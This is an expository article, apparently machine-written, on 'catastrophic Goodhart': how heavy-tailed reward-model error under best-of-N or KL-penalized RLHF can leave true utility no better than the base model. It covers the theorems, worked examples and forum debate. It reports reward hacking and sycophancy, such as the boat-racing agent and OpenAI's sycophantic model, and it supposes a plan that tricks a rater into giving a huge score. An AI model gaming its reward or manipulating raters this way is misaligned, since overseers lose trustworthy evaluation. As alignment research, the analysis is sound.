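# Heavy-tailed reward error and KL regularization, from the 2023 forum posts to the NeurIPS paper on catastrophic Goodhart

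## Goodhart's law, learned rewards and the tails of a distribution

Catastrophic Goodhart is a predicted failure of reward-based training in which a system's score rises without limit while the quality the score stands for ends up no better than before training. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa named the failure in 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the argument to the method developers commonly use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In its analysis, whether the failure can occur depends on how quickly scoring errors become unlikely as they get larger.

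### Selecting on a noisy measure

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its most familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Kwa and colleagues cite from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern. In his *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant quotes an older wording, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

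Neither wording explains why the measure goes bad. Garrabrant distinguishes four mechanisms, and the one behind catastrophic Goodhart is regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, selects for the goal and also for the gap between proxy and goal. Suppose a school admits the top 1% of candidates in an entrance exam. Marks depend on both ability and luck, so these pupils are abler than the average candidate but also had better luck with the questions. On a second exam their average mark would drop, even though nobody cheated and the exam did not get worse.

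V is the true utility, meaning what the designer wants the system to achieve. U is the proxy reward, the measured or learned score that training optimizes in place of V. The error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. For a language model, all three are random variables, because each text sampled from the model has its own proxy reward, true utility and error. For convenience, V is measured relative to its average under the original model, so an expected V of zero after optimization means that optimization has not increased average true utility.

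If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected V at a given U is U multiplied by the share of U's variance that comes from V. With equal variances, a text with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true utility of 2. If the error has four times the variance of V, the expected true utility is 0.8. In both cases it grows in proportion to U, however strong the selection, so the proxy is still worth optimizing even though true utility rises by less than the proxy reward.

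Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, began from this reassuring picture and then argued that it depends heavily on the normal distribution. With another distribution for the error, expected V can rise slightly at first and then fall back to its starting value as selection gets stricter. He also conceded that singling out U − V might be artificial, since we encounter pairs of U and V with nothing labelled as error. Writing U as V + X assumes nothing until we make claims about how X is distributed and how it relates to V.

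### Training on a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. For most of what people want from a language model, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from people's feedback in several steps.

The process starts with a base policy, here a model that developers have already trained to predict text. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the word fragments that make up a text. Annotators judge samples of output, typically by picking the better of two answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and can then score any text. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score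 higher.

The reward model supplies U. Nobody observes V directly, and the two always differ somewhat. Kwa and colleagues name insufficient data and human biases among the causes. The RLHF Book's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy", since the model is a learned approximation to data that capture human preferences incompletely. The lecture cites a sycophantic model that OpenAI wrote about in May 2025. During training, one reward signal had overpowered the primary ones. Offline benchmarks looked good and testers in side-by-side trials preferred the new model, although expert testers had remarked that it "felt off".

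Hand-written rewards go wrong too. Kwa and colleagues give a 2016 example in which an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game got a high score without finishing the course.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effects of optimizing a learned reward without relying on a constant supply of human judgements. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels, so that optimizing a proxy too far can show up as a fall in the gold score. Overoptimization is a measured fall in true reward, or in a stand-in for it, as the proxy reward keeps rising. The fall usually follows an initial gain, so the true reward may end above or below its starting level. The "catastrophic" outcome in the theorems is narrower, since it means that V ends up with no gain over the base policy.

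### The KL penalty

Without any restraint, the last step of RLHF would push the policy towards whatever texts the reward model rates highest, including texts unlike anything the annotators ever judged. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and they measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q it is

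D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence between a new distribution and an old one is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Because the divergence is averaged under P, it is infinite for any policy that puts some probability on an answer the base policy never gives. It stays finite when a policy drops answers. A policy that drops half of the base policy's answers (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats. A large change to a rare answer can also add little divergence. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and scaling everything else down to make room, gives only about 0.08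 nats. That answer becomes 10,000 times more likely, but the large logarithm has a weight of just 1% in the average.

Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the base policy. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U(π)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[U(π)] is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers. The coefficient β is a price: it fixes how much reward one nat of divergence must bring in to be worth having. A large β ties the policy closely to π₀, and a β near zero lets it chase reward almost freely. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. For a language model the divergences at the successive tokens add up, on average over the new policy's answers, to the divergence between the two distributions over whole answers, so one can think about complete texts and forget the tokens.

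Reinforcement learning used KL limits before RLHF to keep a policy close to the one that collected the data, so that estimates of which actions do better than average stay reliable. Kwa and colleagues point out that RLHF already has accurate estimates of that kind. There, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the texts the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors are hopefully small enough that raising the reward also raises true utility. They read the results of Gao and colleagues as support for this view, since true utility started to fall once the divergence grew too large.

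The KL penalty depends only on how much the policy changes the probabilities of texts, regardless of their reward. How much proxy reward a policy can get at a given KL divergence therefore depends on how improbable the highest-scoring texts were under the base policy.

### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a random variable X is Pr(X > x), the probability that X exceeds a level x. The table shows how fast this probability shrinks as x grows for three distributions with standard deviations close to 1: a normal distribution with mean 0, an exponential distribution with mean 1 (tail e^−x), and a power law with tail x^−3 for x above 1.

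| Chance of exceeding | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| Exponential | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Power law | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |

The exponential and the power law give nearly the same probability of a value above 5, but the power law makes a value above 20 some 60,000 times more likely. In a billion draws, one would expect about 125,000 values above 20 from the power law and two from the exponential. One would expect none from the normal distribution, even above 10. It may therefore be hard to tell from a modest sample of ordinary values which kind of tail the distribution has.

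The distributions also differ in how likely a variable already above a high level is to be more than one unit above it. Thomas notes that a normal variable above 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of being above 5, and the chance shrinks with each further step. For the exponential, the chance is 37% at every level. For the power law, it is 86% at a level of 20 and approaches 100% at higher levels.

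Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. This means the tail falls more slowly than every decaying exponential. The power law is heavy-tailed because e^(tx) eventually outgrows x³ for every t > 0. A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed.

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Putting its tail into the definition gives e^((t−1)x), which grows without limit when t is above 1 but vanishes when t is below 1, so the distribution counts as light-tailed. Some of the theorems, however, require the tail to fall faster than every exponential. The 2023 version of the argument ensures this by requiring that the ratio Pr(X > x + 1) / Pr(X > x) go to zero as x grows. The normal distribution meets that condition, but the exponential does not, because its ratio is always about 0.37. Whether a result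 proved for "light tails" covers the exponential therefore depends on which condition the proof uses.

The 2023 theorem about failure also needs something slightly stronger than a heavy tail. X is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

The 2 arises because, for large x, at least one of two draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does. If the sum exceeds x only that often, a large sum is almost always due to one large draw. With standard normal draws, the ratio instead grows without limit as x increases. The sum of two draws exceeds 10 about 100 billion times as often as a single draw does, because two values near 5 are far more likely than one near 10.

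The exponential distribution again falls between the normal and the power law. If two exponential draws sum to 20, every way of dividing the 20 between them is equally likely. Under a normal distribution the most likely division is 10 and 10, and under the power law one draw usually supplies nearly all of the total. For tails of the form e^(−x^c), *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* puts the boundary between these two behaviors at exactly c = 1. The 2023 theorem addresses the same question for V and X, namely which of them accounts for a high proxy reward.

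Subexponential distributions include power laws, the lognormal distribution and distributions with tails like e^(−x^a), where a is between 0 and 1. According to *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the post that contains the proofs, a tail heavier than every exponential is roughly enough to make a reasonably well-behaved distribution subexponential. Such tails are common outside machine learning. Kwa (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, gives as examples returns on financial assets, wealth and income, and sensor errors in robot navigation.

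A language model with a finite context window can receive only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward or an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. They do not specify how large is sufficient.

### Dates of the posts and the paper

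The 2023 theorems model optimization as threshold selection, which keeps only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a level t. The first post that year mentions KL divergence once, in a caveat about the measurements of Gao and colleagues. KL divergence became part of the argument in May 2024, when Kwa's post replaced the threshold with a KL penalty.

- 9 May 2023: *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* appears on LessWrong.
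- 15 May 2023: *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* follows with the proofs.
- 15 May 2024: *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* appears on LessWrong.
- 18 May 2024: an appendix post, *Goodhart in RL with KL*, follows with the proofs.
- 19 July 2024: the first version of the paper, now with Adrià Garriga-Alonso as third author, goes up on the preprint server arXiv. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is also a workshop paper at that summer's ICML, a machine-learning conference.
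- 8 November 2024: the second arXiv version carries the label of NeurIPS 2024, another of the field's main conferences.
- 11 December 2024: Kwa and colleagues have their poster session at NeurIPS.

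## The 2023 argument about selecting above a threshold

The 2023 posts challenge the reassurance drawn from the case of normal distributions, in which expected V rises in proportion to proxy reward U. Thomas met this case as an objection to his earlier belief that hard enough optimization of an imperfect proxy always fails. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* plots U on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical, where the joint density has elliptical contour lines. The average V at each value of U follows a straight line with slope Cov(U, V)/Var(U). This line is flatter than the long axis of the ellipses, but it never turns down, so the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

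Gao and colleagues had proved the formula behind that line in an appendix in 2022. The formula is exact when V and X are both normal. If V is normal and X has a bounded range, it is an approximation that improves as the range shrinks to zero.

A few days before Thomas's post, Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, showed that the straight line can break when some trials are noisier than others. He imagined a government programme that tests 2,000 health treatments whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If every trial is equally noisy, expected quality rises linearly with the measured result. He then let the noise level vary between trials, unobserved, following a lognormal distribution. Expected quality now rises to 0.57 at a measured result of about 2.8 and then declines, because a very high result is mostly evidence that the trial was noisy.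 Thomas and Kwa wrote their post independently but call it something of a sequel to Neyman's.

The question first appeared in a short LessWrong note by Kwa, who was planning a post titled "Heavy-tailed error implies hackable proxy". He and Thomas had spent about five person-days on an unfinished proof, so he asked whether the result was already standard in statistics. He thought it clear that X must be heavy-tailed, with a heavier tail than V. One reader pointed out that if V is always zero, the conclusion also holds for a normally distributed X, and Kwa replied that he was also assuming V had no upper bound.

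A researcher who worked on the overoptimization paper by Gao and colleagues also replied. He wrote that they had run into the same effect but had only proved the case where the error is definitely not heavy-tailed and V keeps rising. He doubted that heavy tails were the main reason for the overoptimization they had measured. He thought it more likely that the error depends on true utility, or that the proxy stops tracking the goal altogether at extreme values, which Garrabrant's taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart.

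### The theorem

Threshold selection keeps only outcomes with U at or above t, so optimizing harder means raising t. Kwa and colleagues reprint the 2023 result as their Theorem 5 and remark that threshold selection could describe an agent that picks at random among all actions it finds acceptable. Threshold selection is also close to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best of 100 roughly corresponds to a threshold that one answer in 100 passes.

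The theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p greater than 1, the ratio t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The conclusion is that E[V | X + V ≥ t] converges to E[V] as t goes to infinity. In the limit, the selected outcomes are no better on average than outcomes picked at random.

The last condition only compares the two tails, so V can be heavy-tailed too. In the main example of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the error has a density proportional to e^(−2√|x|), while V has tails like e^(−v^0.8). Both tails fall more slowly than any exponential, yet the mean of V still returns to its original value as the threshold rises. The proof also assumes that V has a probability density, which the post describes as a convenient and probably unnecessary assumption.

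### A worked example

Let V have the exponential tail e^(−t) and X the power-law tail t^(−3) from the earlier table of tails. V now averages 1 instead of 0, so "no gain" means an expected V of 1. A text can pass a high threshold because of high true utility, high error, or some mixture of the two. The table gives the chance that each variable alone exceeds t, the share of texts that pass, and their average V.

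| t | Pr(V > t) | Pr(X > t) | Texts with U ≥ t | Their average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.008 | 4.6% | 3.33 |
| 7 | 0.00091 | 0.0029 | 0.98% | 3.67 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.001 | 0.18% | 2.58 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000125 | 0.015% | 1.21 |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.000008 | 0.00085% | 1.07 |

At t = 5, texts pass the threshold through high quality about as often as through high error, so selection raises V a good deal. At t = 10, a text is 22 times as likely to pass through error alone as through quality alone, and this ratio grows quickly as t increases. Texts that pass because of a huge error are barely selected for V, so their average V is close to 1, the average without selection.

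The few texts that pass the threshold on quality have a V of at least t, so they could raise the average even though they are rare. Their contribution to the average is roughly t · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t), which here equals t⁴e^(−t). It peaks at 4.7 when t = 4, then falls to 0.45 at t = 10 and 0.0003 at t = 20, because e^(−t) eventually shrinks faster than t⁴ grows.

The best threshold in this example is near 7, which keeps about the top 1% of texts and raises average V to 3.7 times its starting value. Keeping only the top one in 6,700 gives an average V barely higher than picking at random. This decline can't be seen from the proxy reward, because the average U of the selected texts keeps rising with the threshold.

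### The proof in four regions

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. Write f_V for the density of V and define a weight

Q_t(v) = Pr(X > t − v) / Pr(X > t).

The weight is how many times likelier a text is to pass the threshold if its true utility is v than if it is zero. The average V among the texts that pass is then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] = ∫ v f_V(v) Q_t(v) dv / ∫ f_V(v) Q_t(v) dv.

If the weight were 1 for every v, this would be the ordinary average of V. With the tail t^(−3) and t = 1,000, a text with V = 5 has a weight of 1.015, so it is only 1.5% more likely to pass than a text with V = 0. The weight gets large only when v is a sizeable fraction of t, where the density f_V is tiny. The proof has to show that the density there is always small enough to offset the large weight.

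*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* cuts the range of V into four pieces using a function h(t). This function must go to infinity, so that almost all of V's probability eventually lies between −h(t) and h(t), but slowly enough that the weight stays near 1 throughout that interval. For the tail t^(−3), the square root of t works. For a general subexponential X, the proof relies on a textbook on heavy-tailed distributions by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary for the existence of such a function.

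In the first region, V is below −h(t). The weight there is between 0 and 1, so selection can only shrink the region's contribution to the average. That contribution would go to zero even without the weight, because V has a finite mean.

The choice of h makes the weight converge uniformly to 1 between −h(t) and h(t). Almost all of V's distribution lies in this interval, where selection barely changes its shape.

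The third region, from h(t) to t − h(t), contains the mixed cases, where both V and X are moderately large. For two subexponential draws, the chance that both exceed h(t) while their sum exceeds t becomes negligible compared with Pr(X > t) as t grows. Replacing one of the draws by V, whose tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, makes the event rarer by a further factor of t. The proof needs this extra factor because it has to bound V times its probability, and V can be almost as large as t in this region.

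Above t − h(t), V reaches the threshold with little or no contribution from X. For this region, the proof must show that the integral of v · f_V(v) beyond t becomes negligible compared with Pr(X > t). That integral equals t · Pr(V > t) plus the integral of Pr(V > v) beyond t. The theorem's fourth condition makes the first term negligible. It also bounds the second by t^(1−p)/(p − 1) times Pr(X > t), and this bound goes to zero only if p is above 1.

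Similar estimates show that the denominator converges to 1, and the theorem follows.

In the worked example, with t = 20 and h = 4, 96.2% of the texts that pass have V below 4, compared with 98.2% of all texts. Another 3.8% have V between 4 and 16, about double the share among all texts, and 0.008% have V above 16. The average V of the texts that pass is 0.21 higher than the average for all texts. Texts with V below 4 and texts with V between 4 and 16 each account for about half of that increase. Texts with V above 16, which pass mainly on quality, add only 0.0015.

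### How much heavier the error's tail must be

Kwa's first guess, that X needs a heavier tail than V, is too weak a condition. Suppose X has the tail t^(−3) and V has the tail t^(−3.5) for t above 1. The error's tail is heavier, and at large t nearly all texts that pass do so because of their error. The average V of passing texts still grows without limit, roughly as 1.4√t above its starting value, because the rare texts that pass on quality have V high enough to dominate the average. If V's tail is t^(−4), the rarity of these texts offsets their high V, and the average settles at twice its starting value. The gain disappears only if V's exponent exceeds the error's by more than 1. For power laws, the fourth condition with p > 1 requires exactly this.

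The result also requires X to be subexponential, because a heavy tail alone is not enough. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an exercise in which V is normal and the error equals 2ⁿ with probability 2/3ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. This error is heavy-tailed by the usual definition, but the gaps between its possible values keep growing. If t is slightly above 2ⁿ, samples often pass with an error of 2ⁿ and a modestly positive V, so selection favours positive V. If t is halfway between 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹, V cannot plausibly make up the difference, so the error must be 2ⁿ⁺¹ or more and V has no influence on which samples pass. The average V among passing samples therefore keeps swinging between 0 and about 0.44 as t grows, and the limit does not exist.

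If V has the heavier tail, the theorem applies with X and V swapped. If V is subexponential, and X has a finite mean and a tail lighter by more than a factor of t, then the expected error approaches its ordinary average as t rises, and nearly all of a high proxy reward is true utility. If X and V have the same heavy tail, a high U is almost all V or almost all X, with equal probability, so the average V still grows without limit, at about half the rate of U.

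### When the error has a light tail

Theorem 6 is the converse. It again assumes that V and X are independent, and also that V has a finite mean and no upper bound and that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Under these assumptions, E[V | X + V > t] goes to infinity, even if V's tail is much lighter than the error's.

For any level c, the proof compares texts with V below c to texts with V above c + 1. To pass the threshold t, a text of the first kind needs an error above t − c, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for the second kind. By assumption, the probability of the larger error divided by that of the smaller one goes to zero as t grows. Texts of the second kind may be rare, but their rarity is a fixed factor, so the vanishing ratio eventually outweighs it. Texts with V below c therefore become a negligible share of those that pass, and the average V eventually exceeds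 c. Since this holds for every c, the average V grows without bound.

With a standard normal error, raising V from 0 to 1 makes a text about 15,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. With the power-law error, it makes the text only 1.37 times as likely to pass. Selecting for high U therefore strongly favors high V when the error is normal, but only slightly when it follows the power law.

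Theorem 6 covers far more distributions than the formula of Gao and colleagues, but unlike the formula it gives no rate of growth. Suppose the error X is standard normal and V has a very light tail, like e^(−v⁴). The average V grows without bound as the threshold rises, but it is only about 2.9 at a threshold of 100 and about 6.3 at a threshold of 1,000, so nearly all of the proxy reward is error.

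Neither theorem covers the exponential distribution. If X is exponential with mean 1 and V is standard normal, every additional unit of V multiplies a text's chance of passing by e, whatever the threshold. As the threshold rises, the average V of the texts that pass settles at 1, one standard deviation above the average before selection.

### A simulation of best-of-N

Kwa and colleagues checked both theorems on synthetic data for the published paper. They drew V from a normal distribution or from a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, and scaled it to a standard deviation of 2. They drew the error from a normal distribution, a lognormal distribution, a t-distribution with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, or a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean. They scaled the error to a standard deviation of 1 in all but the Lévy case,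 so that most of the variance in U came from true utility. They then selected the sample with the highest U out of N, for N from 1 to 65,536, and ran 100 trials for each N.

With normal error, V rose steadily with N. In five of the six pairings with lognormal or t-distributed error, V rose at first and began to decline at an N of about 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, where the error had 5 degrees of freedom and V had 10, the reported peak came later, at around 100,000, which is odd because the stated maximum N was 65,536. With Lévy error, V never rose significantly above zero.

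The declines were interpreted as consistent with Theorem 5, but one of the five pairings does not meet its conditions. A lognormal tail eventually falls below any power law, so when the error is lognormal and V has a t-distribution, V has the heavier tail and must dominate in the limit. The simulation still shows V declining because its selection is far from that limit. For a lognormal of standard shape, V would dominate again only under selection stricter than one in 10⁴⁰. The theorems describe limits, and over the range of selection that anyone could apply, error with a lighter tail than V can be just as harmful as error with a heavier one.

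### Rating plans written by an AI

Some researchers hope to use AI systems, even untrustworthy ones, for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Thomas and Kwa had this use in mind, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models it as sampling a random document of 10,000 bits, conditional on people rating it highly. V is the true quality of the plan in the document, U is the human rating and X is the rater's error. The hope is reasonable if people can judge a plan much more easily than they can write one. According to the post, alignment researchers disagree on this point, with John Wentworth on one side and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other.

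Suppose the errors X are independent of quality V and selection is arbitrarily strong. According to the theorems, getting plans better than random ones then requires that X not be heavy-tailed if V is light-tailed, and not be much heavier-tailed than V if V is heavy-tailed. Nobody knows which kind of tail the quality of plans has, so the authors recommend making the rating errors light-tailed to be safe. Much of alignment would then consist of building an evaluator that has light-tailed errors, can judge very complicated plans, and is not itself dangerous.

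That argument depends on selection being arbitrarily strong. In the worked example, moderate selection more than tripled the average V despite the heavy-tailed error. Someone who knew both distributions could set the threshold where the average V peaks. Raters would have trouble finding that threshold, because they do not observe V and an ordinary sample of ratings contains little information about the tail.

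A commenter suggested averaging many independent ratings, because averages tend towards a normal distribution, but conceded that real independence between raters would be very hard to get. Averaging helps at moderate thresholds. If each rating has an error with tail t^(−3), a large error is about 10,000 times less likely in the mean of 100 ratings than in a single rating. But the mean's tail still falls as t^(−3), because one extreme rating can cause a large error in the mean. Averaging therefore moves the peak to a higher threshold but doesn't change the limit.

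The post lists two assumptions that real cases violate. The first is that true utility and error are independent, but ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are also harder to judge. The second is that training resembles selection. Reinforcement learning makes many small updates with biases of their own, and Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same amount of optimization. One commenter objected to making selection the default model of training. A reply in the thread said that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gains and later losses came at the same relative rate under both methods. Anyone who expects training to favour true utility over error would have to explain why, since the training signal contains only their sum.

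### The dispute over "catastrophic"

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses the word "catastrophic" because V ends up no better than it would be without any selection. One reader thought this was misleading, since an outcome no worse than the starting point is not very bad. He would keep the word for outcomes far below average. He could imagine someone at an AI company taking the theorem as good news, a proof that optimization does no harm even in the worst case.

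One of the 2023 posts proves that if the true value V and the error X are independent, E[V | X + V > t] is never below E[V]. For any fixed error x, a text passes the threshold if V exceeds t − x, and conditioning a variable on being large cannot lower its average. The same holds after averaging over all values of x. The guarantee depends on independence. The second exercise in the same post is to construct a case of dependent error where selection drives V towards minus infinity, even though the proxy is right on average at every level of V.

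The reply on the authors' behalf was that they had considered the connotation and found no better name. They meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing its ability at one task while it trains on another. They had set aside outcomes worse than the baseline because other researchers had already formalized how optimizing one goal can damage another. They found it more interesting that optimization can fail even when the error is unrelated to true utility, though according to the same reply extremal Goodhart is probably the more important problem overall.

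The reply also questioned whether the baseline is harmless. For a company that trains a raw language model into an assistant, no gain over the base model means that the alignment training achieved nothing. For a system much more capable than people, an action drawn at random from those it might take could irreversibly put the world into a random state, which the reply called a global catastrophe. That second argument depends on the base distribution, which the theorem does not specify. If the base distribution is the ordinary output of a present-day language model, "catastrophic" means that the training effort was wasted.

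## The assumption that error is independent of true value

Both 2023 theorems, and the guarantee that selection never lowers average V, assume that the error X is independent of true utility V. Independence means that X has the same distribution at every value of V, so knowing that a text is excellent would not help predict how far the reward model overrates or underrates it. Real scores easily violate this. For example, if a test has a maximum mark, markers can underrate a perfect answer but cannot overrate it.

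The error X can be unbiased without being independent of the true value V. A proxy is unbiased if its average error is zero at every true value, meaning E[X | V = v] = 0 for all v. X and V are then uncorrelated, but the error's spread and tail weight may still change with V.

The no-harm guarantee needs independence only to ensure that, at every threshold, a better text is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Some kinds of dependence preserve this ordering, and the guarantee still holds under them.

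### Unbiased error that selects for the worst texts

Thomas and Kwa built such a case in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. A fair coin flip determines the sign of the error, and its size depends on V. They note that the construction works for any V with a finite mean and no lower bound, provided the error grows fast enough.

For an example that is easy to calculate, let V have the density ½e^(−|v|), which is symmetric around zero. If V is zero or more, there is no error. If V is negative, the error is plus or minus v² + |v|, with equal probability. A text with V = −5 then gets a proxy reward of 25 half the time and −35 the other half, which averages to the correct −5.

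A text can pass a threshold of 25 in two ways. Its quality can be at least 25, which has a probability of about 7 in a trillion, or its quality can be −5 or worse and the coin can land the right way, which happens about once in 600 texts. Nearly all the texts that pass are therefore bad, and their average V is −6. Mild selection still helps, since a threshold of 1 gives an average V of 0.67, but the average falls to −1.3 at a threshold of 4 and −11 at 100.

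The error in this example has enormous variance at very negative V. Thomas and Kwa left finding an example with bounded variance as a further exercise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that one exists in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In their example, V is never positive and −V is exponential. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every V, but its density falls as a power law whose exponent drops from 5 at V = 0 towards 4 as V gets worse. The error therefore has slightly heavier tails for the worst texts, and expected V goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

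Expected V falls extremely slowly, however, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the threshold, so it would reach −10 only at a threshold of more than 10⁴⁰ standard deviations of the error. The coin-flip example is much more worrying because its harm appears at selection strengths that people actually use.

Elsewhere in the paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume independence and also find that the outcome depends on the tails. They call Goodhart's law "strong" when U and V are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Even in their example of the strong case with a bounded goal, expected V falls only to what it would be without selection, as the no-harm guarantee implies.

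A rule of thumb for that example is that selecting less than about the top √(ρ⁻² − 1) of candidates makes their average V start to decline, where ρ is the correlation between U and V before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%. The rule does not hold for every distribution. In a calculation where V also followed a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, the decline began only at about the top one in four million.

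### Objections and replies on the forum

A LessWrong reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised its use of mathematics but found independence implausible. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the ordinary situations they have in mind. In other situations the proxy may be unrelated to the goal, or even opposed to it. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. The reviewer made the same point about rating AI-written research plans. A capable expert can normally judge a plan well by reading it, but superhumanly clever manipulation in the plan would destroy the relationship between the expert's opinion and the plan's quality. The reviewer did not expect the result to behave like independent noise.

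Another reader objected to the equation U = V + X itself. If U and V are two arbitrary functions and X is defined as U − V, then X can't be independent of V, because it is computed from V. If U and V are unrelated, the covariance of X and V is exactly −Var(V). If both are also normal, the error is normal too and has a very light tail, yet selecting for high U doesn't increase the expected value of V at any threshold. Light-tailed error therefore doesn't protect against a proxy that is unrelated to the goal.

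El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case where error arises from a mistaken model. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and the user's stated taste drifts towards what they have already consumed. The proxy and the true score use the same formula for satisfaction, but the proxy underestimates how strongly past content shapes taste. Over 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

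They also point out that if the proxy has no long upper tail but the goal has long tails, large positive errors occur essentially only when the goal is very negative. Overoptimization would then depend mostly on whether the goal's upper or lower tail is heavier. They call this speculative, since their theorems assume independence.

In the thread under the 2023 post, the authors defended independence as a toy model. Some features of a plan, such as a solution to a real technical problem, raise its rating and also make it good, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without making the plan better. A feature that produces a huge error, such as a trick that gets the rater to type a very large number, would probably be aimed at the rating and have little effect on quality.

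This defence supports the theorem about failure better than the theorem about success. The failure theorem, which covers heavy-tailed error, requires only that texts with a huge error are of ordinary quality. The success theorem also requires that good texts are as likely as bad ones to have a large error, and the authors conceded that they were less sure about the independence of features that affect V.

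Even the first half assumes that persuasion doesn't reduce quality. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which it does. In that model, people value several features of the world, and increasing any of them uses some of a limited supply of resources. An optimizer that has instructions about only some of the features takes resources away from the rest. One commenter found the model's assumption about resources too strong, because it excludes improvements that make everyone better off without a tradeoff.

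Dependence can also prevent the failure. A commenter suggested joint distributions of V and X with elliptical contours, like the normal case but with heavier tails. Suppose the tail of V falls roughly like e^(−√v) and that of X like e^(−√(x/2)). If V and X are independent, the 2023 theorem applies and the gain in V vanishes in the limit. If they keep these tails but their joint density has elliptical contours, the expected V given U is one fifth of U for every value of U. X and V are uncorrelated in both cases, but in the elliptical case extreme errors tend to occur with extreme values of V.

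The authors replied that elliptical contours could arise if every feature of a text affected both V and X, in proportions that varied at random. They were not sure this was as natural as independence. They also admitted assuming independence partly because the proof was already hard enough. In the 2024 paper, Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

### Kwa's counterexample

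One of the authors had guessed in the discussion that selection might still work under a weaker assumption, namely that the error was light-tailed at each value of V and V itself was reasonably well behaved. Kwa found a counterexample, which Kwa and colleagues later put in a footnote of the paper.

In the counterexample, V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased. If X had variance 4 at every V, expected V would grow without limit as the threshold rises. According to both Kwa's forum text and the footnote, expected V goes to 0 in the counterexample.

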